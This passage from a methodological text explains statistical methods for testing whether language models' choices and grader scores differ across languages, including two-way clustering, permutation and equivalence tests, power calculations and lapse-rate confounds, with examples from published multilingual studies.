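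Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. It can arise from borrowing between neighbours as well as from common descent, as Roberts and colleagues point out.

Roberts and colleagues tested how much this mattered for Chen's finding by reanalysing his survey data, in which people reported whether their families had saved money in the past year. They fitted a mixed model that gave every country, language family and linguistic area its own baseline rate of saving and its own effect of future tense. In the data up to 2009, speakers of weak-future languages had about 1.5 times the odds of saving, but including future tense did not significantly improve the model's fit (p = 0.10). When they added newer data, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and the p-value rose to 0.28, while the effect of having a job remained strong.

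The result depended heavily on letting the effect of future tense vary by country, language family and area. When the effect was held constant across them, the p-value for the full data was 0.0002. The effect seemed to be stronger among Indo-European languages, which may have produced much of the overall correlation.

Chen's correlation passed six of their eight other tests. In one, they repeatedly drew samples with only one language from each family, and speakers of strong-future languages saved less in 99% of the samples. In another, only two of 192 other linguistic features predicted saving better than future tense did. The two tests it failed compared languages only within families. It narrowly failed one of these, because 5.5% of random shuffles within families gave a stronger correlation than the real data, and the conventional limit is 5%.

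The mixed model deserves the most weight because it was the only method that accounted for country, language family and area together without averaging people's answers by language. But the other results are a reason not to dismiss the correlation entirely.

### Clustering in two directions

Two answers can be correlated because they share a language or because they share a problem. For a claim that covers both new languages and new problems, Cameron and Miller describe two-way clustering. The researcher calculates the variance three times, clustering by language, by problem and by the combination of the two, and then computes

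V = V(language) + V(problem) − V(combination)

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include the correlation among answers that share a language and a problem.

For GPT-3.5's average choice share of 22%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, while two-way clustering by language and problem gives about 2.2. Goli and Singh's regressions imply standard errors of about 1.8 points with clustering by language, 1.3 by problem and 0.4 by combination of language and problem, so the two-way standard error is √(1.8² + 1.3² − 0.4²) ≈ 2.2 points.

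For the comparison of weak and strong future tenses, clustering by language alone is nearly sufficient, because every problem appears in every language and its influence mostly cancels out. Clustering by problem as well matters more when the problems differ between languages. Two-way clustering needs many languages and many problems, and with few clusters it can produce a negative variance.

When a study tests several models, each model's answers can form a further cluster. If the study makes claims only about the models it compares, say five of them, it doesn't need to cluster by model. A claim about language models in general would require clustering by model, but five models from a handful of companies are a poor sample of language models.

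### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the number of clusters, not the number of answers. With few clusters it is usually too small, because the regression fits the languages in the data more closely than it would fit new ones. Cameron and Miller report simulations with no real effect, in which a correct test would find one 5% of the time. The table shows how often the tests found one.

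| Number of clusters | Ordinary clustered standard error | With a correction for few clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

The correction is equivalent to leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. It helps, but with five languages the test still gives false positives almost three times as often as it should.

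The ordinary test finds false effects more often when clusters differ in size. In a simulation with ten clusters, half with 10 observations and half with 50, it found a false effect 18.3% of the time. A study could have clusters this unequal if a model refused most questions in some languages. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean anything from under 20 to under 50 clusters of equal size, so 22 languages may well be too few. At a minimum, a researcher should replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, which is 2.09 for the comparison of ten languages with twelve.

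The wild cluster bootstrap does not use a standard multiplier. To test the effect of future tense, the researcher first fits the regression with that effect set to zero and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values. The researcher then tosses a coin for each language and, if it lands heads, reverses the signs of all that language's residuals. Adding the residuals back to the fitted values creates an artificial data set in which future tense has no effect but answers in the same language are still correlated.

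The researcher then estimates the effect in the artificial data and divides it by its clustered standard error. After 999 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose ratio is at least as far from zero as the ratio in the real data. With five languages, the coin tosses have only 32 possible combinations, and two of them always give a ratio exactly as far from zero as the real one. The p-value therefore can't fall below about 6%, however large the effect is.

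A permutation test is easier to explain and needs only one choice share per language. If future tense makes no difference, the labels "weak" and "strong" are arbitrary. There are 646,646 ways to give ten of the 22 languages the label "weak". The researcher calculates the difference between the groups for each of these ways, or for several thousand chosen at random, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

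This test treats the languages as interchangeable, so it assigns labels to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish separately, although the three probably inherited their type of future tense from a common ancestor. Shuffling labels only within families would account for this shared descent. But Indo-European is the only family here with languages of both types, so only its labels could change, which leaves 495 arrangements of four weak and eight strong languages. All four weak languages are Germanic, so even a significant result could reflect something else they have in common.

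A similar test can compare two languages on a few problems. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that uses this test to compare two models by randomly reversing the sign of their difference on each problem. With 12 or fewer problems, the library tries every combination of signs, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Clustered standard errors or a mixed model

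Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model over clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as translated ones. The two methods are closely related. If each cluster has its own random constant with variance τ², any two answers in a cluster have covariance τ². Adding up these covariances over all pairs gives, on average, the same extra term as Miller's formula.

The clustered standard error and the mixed model can give different results when the correlation differs between clusters, for example when a language model answers some problems the same way every time and others almost at random. The clustered standard error uses the correlation found in each cluster, while the mixed model uses one value of τ² for all clusters. Mandujano Reyes suggests treating a gap between the two as a sign that the mixed model's assumptions are wrong.

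The mixed model's main advantage is that it can estimate how much of the variation comes from problems, languages and language families. But it gives a correct standard error only if it includes the right terms. A model for the effect of future tense could be

ln[P(later) / P(sooner)] = α + γS + uₗ + aᵢ + bᵢₗ

where S is 1 for languages with a strong future tense and 0 for the others, and γ is the effect of interest. The terms aᵢ and bᵢₗ play the same roles as in the earlier mixed-effects logit, and the new term uₗ is the departure of language l from the average of its group. If the researcher leaves out uₗ, the model treats the 63 Malay problems as 63 separate pieces of evidence about grammar, which is the same mistake as clustering by language, delay and interest rate.

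A mixed model can also let γ differ between language families, as Roberts and colleagues did, but only families with both types of language provide direct evidence about such differences. In their data up to 2009, ten of the 15 families had only one type. Among Goli and Singh's 22 languages, eight of the nine families have only one type, so a mixed model would have almost no data for estimating how the effect varies. For a data set this small, a permutation test on the 22 choice shares requires fewer assumptions.

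## Testing whether languages differ at all, and by how much

Twenty-two languages make 231 pairs. If a model chose identically in every language and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about 12 pairs would be significant by chance. Choosing which pair to test after seeing the results is just as misleading. Suppose the true choice shares are equal in all 22 languages, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 3 points. The highest and lowest estimates will typically be 11 or 12 points apart, and an ordinary test of those two languages would give a p-value of about 0.007. At least one pair would look significant in about 94% of such studies.

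The problem is smaller with fewer comparisons, but it remains. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested the six pairs without correction, at least one false difference appeared 19% of the time.

The number of language pairs with a statistically significant difference is also a poor measure of how much languages differ. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) reports differences in how often models declined to answer for nearly all the language pairs it tested. That is far more than chance would produce, but the differences could be large, or small and precisely measured. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Gurgurov and colleagues in which larger models had more language pairs with significantly different political positions. Larger models may vary more between languages, or they may just answer more consistently, which makes small differences easier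 to detect.

### One test for all the languages

A joint test asks whether all the languages could have the same choice share. The Wald test starts from the 21 language effects relative to English. It puts them in a list b, puts their variances and covariances in a table V, and computes

W = b′V⁻¹b

For a single effect, W is the square of the ratio of the effect to its standard error. With several effects, V also accounts for the correlation between them, since they all use the same English answers. W is the same whichever language is the reference. If the languages don't differ, W exceeds 32.7 only 5% of the time.

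That threshold treats V as known. In a design like Goli and Singh's, with standard errors clustered by problem, the researcher must estimate 21 variances and 210 covariances from 63 problems. An F test allows for the error in these estimates, which raises the threshold for W to about 56. With 21 problems or fewer, the researcher cannot calculate the test.

Repeated-measures analysis of variance needs fewer problems. It compares the variation between the languages' averages with the variation that remains after fitting a constant for each language and each problem. But it also assumes that the gap between two languages varies across problems by the same amount for every pair of languages. This could be false if, for example, results in Malay and Indonesian nearly always rise and fall together. Mandujano Reyes recommends the method for comparing several models before testing any pair.

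Cochran's Q is a joint test for data with one yes-or-no answer per problem in each language. Suppose a model answers 100 problems once each in English, Malay and Russian, and chooses the later sum 41, 52 and 37 times. It chooses the later sum in all three languages on 30 problems, in two languages on 10, in one on 20 and in none on 40. The formula is

Q = (L − 1) × (L × ΣC² − N²) / (L × N − ΣR²)

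L is the number of languages, C is the number of times the model chose the later sum in a given language, R is the number of languages in which it chose the later sum on a given problem, and N is the total number of later choices, here 130. Q is 2 × 362/60, or 12.1, well above the 5% threshold of 6.0.

An ordinary chi-squared test on the same counts gives 4.9, which is not significant. It treats the 300 answers as unrelated, whereas Q uses only the 30 problems on which the answers differ between languages. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used the ordinary test to compare models' stances across languages. Its p-values were close to zero, so the test's lower sensitivity did not affect the conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Q to compare refusals of the same prompts under five different cues, and the calculation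 is the same with languages in place of cues.

### The true spread

A joint test can be significant when the differences are too small to matter, so a study also needs to estimate their size. Random error makes the observed shares vary more than the true ones. The researcher can subtract it:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

If the observed shares have a standard deviation of 8 points and their typical error is 3 points, the true standard deviation is about √(64 − 9), or 7.4 points. If the observed standard deviation is 3.5 points, the true one is only about 1.8. The calculation can produce a negative variance, which researchers report as zero. A small true spread could easily give the same result.

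The errors to subtract are those that move one language relative to the others, because errors shared by every language cancel out.

The number of languages limits how well anyone can estimate the spread. With 22 languages, the 95% interval around 7.4 points runs from about 5.4 to 11.0. With five languages and the same observed figures, it runs from about 3.7 to 22.8.

Random error also exaggerates the extremes. The language with the highest share probably has a high true share and some luck as well. Shrinkage corrects for the luck by moving each estimate towards the average of all the languages. The fraction of the distance from the average that remains is

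true variance / (true variance + squared standard error of that language)

In the example this fraction is 55/64, or 86%, so an estimate 15 points above the average shrinks to about 13 points above it. If many refusals had raised that language's standard error to 6 points, the fraction would be 60% and the estimate would shrink to 9 points above the average. Shrinkage suits a ranking of many languages when the researcher has no prior reason to expect any particular one to stand out. A company that planned from the start to compare only Malay with English should report the unshrunk difference.

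### Which languages differ

If the joint test is significant, readers will want to know which languages differ. Comparing each language with English takes 21 tests, instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair. Those 21 are enough when the question is whether English results hold in the other languages.

Holm's method controls the chance of any false finding. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false findings among all those reported. It compares the k-th lowest of m p-values with 0.05 × k/m, finds the highest p-value that passes, and accepts that result and all those with lower p-values. The table applies both methods to invented results for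 five languages.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | passes both |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | passes both |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 | passes Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.04 | fails both |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 | fails both |

Holm's method is the better choice for a public claim that a model treats speakers of a particular language differently, while Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for choosing which languages to examine further. Either method has to cover every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones. When Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs in a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight differences between adjacent models were not significant. A ranking of languages by patience would need the same check.

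After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, Kumar found significantly lower stereotype scores than in English for 28 of 70 combinations of model and language. But all ten models were tested on the same translations, so the 70 results weren't independent, and the correction doesn't change that. Kumar therefore also averaged over the models and tested each language once. This second test gave clear results for Hindi, Korean and Swahili, and borderline results for Arabic, Chinese and French.

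### Claiming that languages do not differ

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too little data to detect one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. Singh audited 16 such claims and found that no one had stated in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent.

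An equivalence test requires that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the researcher tests whether the language effect is above −5 and, separately, whether it is below +5. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, and only then. An estimated effect of 1 point with a standard error of 1.5 passes, because the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, so the result is inconclusive.

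The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), changing the instructions from Italian to the language of the text raised one system's score by 0.006. The two versions were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, but the result was inconclusive with a margin of 0.01. A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found all 12 models equivalent in the two languages, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin would be too wide for most studies of choices, since a rise from 20% to 29% could count as equivalent.

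To claim that no language differs from English by more than 5 points, a researcher has to show equivalence within that margin for all 21 languages. The tests need no further correction for multiple comparisons, because every one of them must pass to support the claim, but the estimate for each language has to be precise.

### How many problems

The number of problems needed to detect a 5-point language effect follows from the variance formula for paired comparisons. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

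N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / 0.05²

As before, ω measures how much the language effect varies across problems, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single draws, and K is the number of draws. If the choice share is 16% and answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, σ₁² and σ₂² are each 0.067.

| Variation in the effect across problems (ω) | Draws per problem and language | Problems needed |
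|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 42 |
| 10 points | 10 | 74 |
| 25 points | 1 | 618 |
| 25 points | 10 | 238 |
| 25 points | 100 | 200 |

If the effect varies by 25 points across problems, a study with 63 problems and ten draws has only about a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point average effect. Meeting the strictest of Holm's thresholds for 21 languages raises the number of problems needed from 238 to about 460.

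Showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 260 problems if the true effect is zero. The formula in Singh would give about 190, but it accounts for the estimate being too far from zero in only one direction. Because the estimate can be too far off in either direction, a test with that sample size has 60% power, not the stated 80%. The paper's required sample sizes should be about 39% larger.

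Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that a study does find. Kumar added artificial shifts of known size to the data. With about 360 items, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in only 19%. The average drops in the unaltered data ranged from 0.007 to 0.030. Drops that small usually reach significance only when chance makes them look larger, so the significant ones are probably overestimates. Kumar calculates that detecting a gap of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items.

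### Paraphrases as a placebo

Even a precisely measured difference between languages may come from how the problems are worded. A placebo test checks for this by treating several English wordings of the same problems as if they were different languages. Suppose the noise-corrected standard deviation is 4 points across the English wordings and 7.4 points across the real languages. If each language had only one wording, the 7.4 points include the effect of wording, and removing it leaves √(7.4² − 4²), or about 6.2 points. This assumes that rewording matters as much in the other languages as it does in English. Using several wordings in each language would test that assumption.

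When a question is put in several wordings in each of two languages, a permutation test can check whether answers differ more between the languages than between wordings in the same language. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) measured how closely models' answers agreed across ten paraphrases, then shuffled the paraphrases between the two languages 5,000 times. Agreement was significantly higher within a language than between languages in every model tested. Ten paraphrases are close to the minimum for this test. They can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the exact p-value can't fall below about 0.8%.

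The same comparison works for written reasoning. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the steps in models' explanations when the final answers were correct. In every combination they tested, explanations for two English paraphrases of a question were more alike than an explanation in English and one in another language.

The placebo test depends on the quality of its paraphrases. Kumar's translations into German and back often returned the original sentence, which made the apparent effect of rewording too small, while Japanese produced much larger changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also translated through German, and nine of their 62 English statements were unchanged, including two of those that had contributed most to the language shifts. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that paraphrases can carry different information,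 so there is no theoretical reason for a model to treat two of them more alike than a sentence and its translation.

Amayuelas and colleagues used a mild placebo in their study of political passages, replacing one word or phrase in the prompt with a near-synonym. After correction for noise, this moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A new translation would replace every phrase in the prompt, so it could move the result more than one synonym does. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain a good part of it.

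### Compared with a change of task

The purpose of a request can also change a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models either answered directly or chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. All prompts were in English. For each model and question, the study compared every pair of these contexts, and 37% of the 300 comparisons showed a significant difference.

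The study ran the same test on smaller changes for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce, and 3 of 30 is too few to show whether paraphrasing had any effect.

Trhlik and colleagues also re-examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that large models have coherent values. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. Trhlik and colleagues reported that the values remained coherent after translation into seven languages. When they repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes, the rankings were very similar across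 the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The rate at which a model trades one outcome for another was less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise alone would push this ratio above 1, just as it would create a gap between the highest and lowest of 22 languages. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, a measure that is less sensitive to extreme estimates.

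We can't tell from these figures whether context matters more than language, because the study didn't vary the language and its units differ from those of the language studies. But they suggest that a language effect measured with a bare question may not apply when a user asks for a news article. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found direct evidence that language and context interact. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust shift between Spanish and English when it answered as itself, but it did show one when told to answer as a supporter of certain Argentine political movements.

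### Averages that hide reversals

Averaging over models can hide opposite effects, such as those found for GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large on the Political Compass. Across the five models in that study, the mean economic shift from English to Spanish was only 0.05 units, but the standard deviation was 1.4. Researchers should therefore test whether the language effects are the same in every model before reporting an average.

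Models sometimes show similar patterns of differences between languages. In the data of Amayuelas and colleagues, the correlation between one model's pattern and the average of the others is 0.61, rising to about 0.9 after correction for noise. Averaging over topics is misleading in these data because no language was consistently on one side. A constant lean in each language accounted for 1.0% of the total variance, while leans that differed by topic accounted for 6.4%.

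The same cancellation happens between individual problems. If a model switches to the later sum in Malay on 20 problems out of 100 and away from it on another 20, the average effect is zero, but a user would get a different answer on 40% of the problems. Singh measured this in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the median difference in score. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

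The flip rate, meaning how often the answer changes, therefore belongs beside the mean. But answers also flip when nothing changes except the random draw. If a model chooses the later sum with probability p₁ in English and p₂ in Russian, one answer in each language will differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two English answers differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two Russian ones with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of these two from the flip rate between languages leaves exactly

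(p₁ − p₂)²

In the invented Russian figures, the language effect was +20 points on one problem and −15 on the other. The raw flip rate is 46%, but repeating the question in the same language would give 43%. The remaining 3.1% is the average squared effect. Its square root, 17.7 points, describes the typical size of the effect on a problem far better than the mean of +2.5.

The natural baselines for a difference between languages are a repeat of the same prompt and a paraphrase. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models departed from their usual clinical decision in 3% of repeats and in fewer than 9% of trials with a paraphrased case. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared three ways of reframing a decision with plain paraphrases. One changed the model's decision 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, another 9 points more often, and the third almost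 no more often.

Kumar's Spanish results show why both measures are necessary. The average score in Spanish was 0.007 below the English average, a gap no larger than rewording produces. Yet the models preferred a different continuation on 37% of the Spanish items, compared with about 30% when the English was reworded. Kumar read the scores directly from the models' probabilities, so random draws can't explain the difference.

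## When the model knows one language better than another

A test can show that a model's choices differ between languages without showing that its preferences do. If a model reads Malay less well than English, it may misread a date, mix up the options, or guess. Any of these can change the choice share.

### Resource level and its substitutes

Developers rarely publish how much training text they used in each language, so studies of resource level rely on substitutes. A common one is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Common Crawl runs an automatic language detector on each page and counts the page under its main language. The share is easy to look up, but it describes the archive before developers filter it, and automatic labels can be badly wrong for small languages. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource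 NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, checked a large collection of English–Luxembourgish sentence pairs and found that in over 99% of them the "Luxembourgish" sentence was in another language.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model knows a language. Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers. Yoruba and Igbo each have 50 to 100 times as many, but they have fewer Wikipedia articles and less text in Common Crawl. Even so, Philippy and colleagues report that large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in the major languages around it, and often confuse it with German.

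Studies also sort the same languages into different resource classes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Indonesian, with more than 1% of Common Crawl, in its top class and Hindi in its middle one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification that ranks Hindi high and Indonesian in the middle. If a model were more patient in Hindi than in Indonesian, the first classification would link patience to having less text, and the second would link it to having more.

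A third substitute is the number of text units a model needs for the same content. The software that splits text into units learns from training data, so it tends to keep common words whole in well-covered languages and break up words in the others. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), earlier work by Petrov and colleagues found that the number of units varies between languages by a factor of 2 to 15. But the count also depends on the script. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) found the most units per word in Chinese, which has plenty of training text but doesn't mark the boundaries between words. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that models were less accurate in languages with more units per word. The trend appeared in all 50 combinations of model and subject but was statistically significant in only 24. Since languages with little training text also tend to need more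 units, the count may only reflect the amount of text.

The most direct measure of how well a model knows a language is its accuracy on tasks in that language, which depends as much on the model as on the language. In the medical test *HealMed* (2026), five proprietary models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six higher-resource languages, while Qwen3-32B scored 21.7 points lower. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a translation score of 75.4 for Gemini-3-Flash on African and South American languages, and 43.7 for the next best model.

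Accuracy also changes with each generation of models. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, while the score for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. But *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between English and other languages. A study of choices therefore needs to measure how well each model it tests knows each language.

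An accuracy score usually reflects writing ability and subject knowledge as well as reading. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) isolated reading by giving five models the same articles in 18 languages while keeping the questions and answers in English. On the more demanding questions, the score for matching the reference answer was 0.456 with English articles, 0.395 with Portuguese ones, and on average 0.078 below English across the 16 other languages. The gap was generally larger in languages with fewer resources (a rank correlation of −0.59), but neither the script nor the number of text units was conclusively linked to it.

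The relationship was loose, however. Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. The articles come from the publisher of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which translates into many small languages, so models may have seen an unusual amount of this kind of text in Swahili. They might understand a choice about money written in Swahili less well than they understand these articles.

### Guesses that look like preferences

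A lapse rate of λ, the share of answers that ignore the content of the options, turns a true choice share of p into (1 − λ)p + λ/2. If p is the same in two languages but their lapse rates are λ₁ and λ₂, the second language's share minus the first's is

(λ₂ − λ₁) × (½ − p)

This is a language effect produced entirely by guessing. Its direction depends on what the model would choose if it understood the problem.

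| True share in both languages | Observed with 5% lapses | Observed with 40% lapses | False language effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.5% | 68% | −10.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 21.5% | 32% | +10.5 |

With generous offers the model looks less patient in the language it knows less well, and with poor offers it looks more patient.

Guessing can also hide a real difference. If the true share is 80% in the first language and 97.5% in the second, lapse rates of 5% and 40% produce an observed share of 78.5% in both.

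Accuracy in some languages is low enough to allow lapse rates as high as 40%. On a test with two options, a model that errs only when it guesses has an accuracy of 1 − λ/2. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports such a test. The best models scored about 99% in the languages with the most resources, which implies a lapse rate of about 2%. In the languages with the fewest resources, all the models scored between 60% and 69%, which implies lapse rates of 62% to 80%. At those rates, a true share of 80% would appear as 56% to 61%. These lapse rates are probably too high for a simple choice about money, because a model can fail a test of linguistic detail and still identify which sum is larger.

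### Noise and the trade-off

A model may also weigh the sums and dates in every answer but do so less reliably in the language it knows less well. In the logit model, this raises the noise parameter μ, which shrinks the weights on money and waiting but leaves their ratio unchanged. Swait and Louviere (1993) made this argument about consumers in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. Measures like a discount rate or the exchange rate between two goods depend only on such ratios, so they remain comparable across languages when only the noise differs.

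They also proposed a test that compares two models. The first has separate coefficients for each language. The second has one set of coefficients for both languages, but multiplies them all by a single scale factor in one language. If each set consists of a constant, a weight on money and a weight on waiting, the first model has six parameters and the second has four. If the first fits significantly better, a difference in noise cannot fully explain the difference between the languages.

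Ratios can also stay nearly the same when the model sometimes guesses at random, but only if the offers are well chosen. In the first invented example, the model chose the later sum 20% of the time when it was 1,050 tokens and 70% of the time when it was 3,000, which put the point of indifference near 2,010 tokens. A lapse rate of 40% changes these shares to 32% and 62%. The estimated noise parameter rises from 0.47 to 0.84, but the point of indifference falls only slightly, to about 1,985 tokens.

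That works because one offer is below the point of indifference and the other is above it. A more decisive model might accept 1,050 tokens 2% of the time and 1,400 tokens 10% of the time, which implies indifference near 2,030 tokens, above both offers. With 40% lapses, the shares become 21% and 26%, and the same calculation puts indifference at about 4,300. The guesses make the model look more patient by its choice share but less patient by its estimated point of indifference, which more than doubles. Goli and Singh's discount rates for GPT-4 are vulnerable to this error because even their most generous offers barely reached its estimated point of indifference.

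Easy problems help distinguish guessing from a larger noise parameter, μ. If a model would normally choose the later sum 70% of the time, doubling μ lowers the share to 60% and a lapse rate of 40% lowers it to 62%, and these are hard to tell apart. On an easier problem, where it would normally choose the later sum 99% of the time, doubling μ lowers the share to 91% and the same lapse rate lowers it to 79%.

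### When weak command pushes answers one way

The effects of weak command can look systematic as well as random. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on the same tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 became less consistent outside English. Its success rate was 9.1 points lower than in English when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points lower when all three had to succeed. But most of the other agents failed the same tasks every time, so extra attempts did not make up the loss.

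Zhou and colleagues found a shift in one direction in models that grade other models' answers. Developers use such graders to compare systems, filter harmful text and train new models. The study tested four judges, which are ordinary language models asked to give a mark from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which are trained to output a score directly. Each grader scored the same answers in 23 languages, with 100 answers per language in each of four categories: ordinary conversation, harder conversation, reasoning and safety. The paper describes the translations as professional and checked by people. The judges' instructions were in the same language as the answer.

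The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less text. The table shows average scores for nine of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardised, so only differences between languages matter.

| Language | Judges, all categories | Judges, ordinary conversation | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 4.14 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 4.00 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
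| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 3.35 | 3.81 | 0.07 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | 3.80 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | 3.73 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | 3.72 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 3.61 | −0.07 |

For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. It was weaker for the judges. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73, but both are well behind today's best models.

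Guessing cannot explain the judges' marks for ordinary conversation. Marks spread evenly from 1 to 5 would average 3, so more guessing in Hindi should have pulled the Hindi average down towards 3, but it was 4.14, compared with 3.72 in English.

The shift matters when a decision depends on a grader's score. For each reward model and category, Zhou and colleagues used the median score as the pass mark for all languages and counted the answers that passed in each. In the harder conversations, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 43 percentage points. On safety questions, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It scored a poor answer to the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter using the common pass mark would have blocked only the English version.

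The usual quality check for graders does not detect this. It tests whether the grader scores the better of two answers higher, and the reward models mostly did so in every language. If a language adds a constant to every score, the constant cancels when the grader compares two answers in that language.

The same cancellation matters when designing a choice experiment. A model that tended to approve of whatever is written in Hindi would answer "yes" more often to "Would you accept 3,000 tokens in thirteen months?", but this tendency would cancel in a choice between that offer and 1,000 tokens in one month. The tendency cancels completely only if the language shifts both options equally. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variance was specific to particular combinations of language and answer.

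### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model applies a lower standard to text when it is less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty mainly by how improbable an answer was under the language model that each reward model was built on. They multiplied the probabilities of all the text units in the answer and took the negative logarithm to get its total surprise. They did not divide by the number of units, because text in a less familiar language has both more total surprise and more units, so dividing would nearly cancel the difference between languages. For one model, total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, while surprise per unit was almost the same.

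Languages with more total surprise received higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 for all the reward models combined but 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models, and the lowest was not significant. Two of the judges also gave higher scores in languages where their repeated judgments disagreed more.

Uncertainty did not fully explain the scores. Zhou and colleagues regressed the scores on total surprise and then added a constant for each language. The constants improved the fit significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, explaining 1.5% to 19% of the variance beyond what surprise explained. Within a single language, more surprising answers often received lower scores, particularly in conversation, which is the reverse of the pattern between languages.

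This is weaker evidence against the uncertainty explanation than it seems. Because the regressions give each language its own constant, they estimate the effect of surprise only by comparing different answers in the same language. A long answer has more total surprise than a short one, and it may deserve a different score because of what it says. Zhou and colleagues' equation includes a term for the content of each answer, but their regressions leave it out. The regressions show that differences between languages remain after controlling for surprise measured this way, but they can't show how much of those differences comes from the model being less sure in Hindi than in English.

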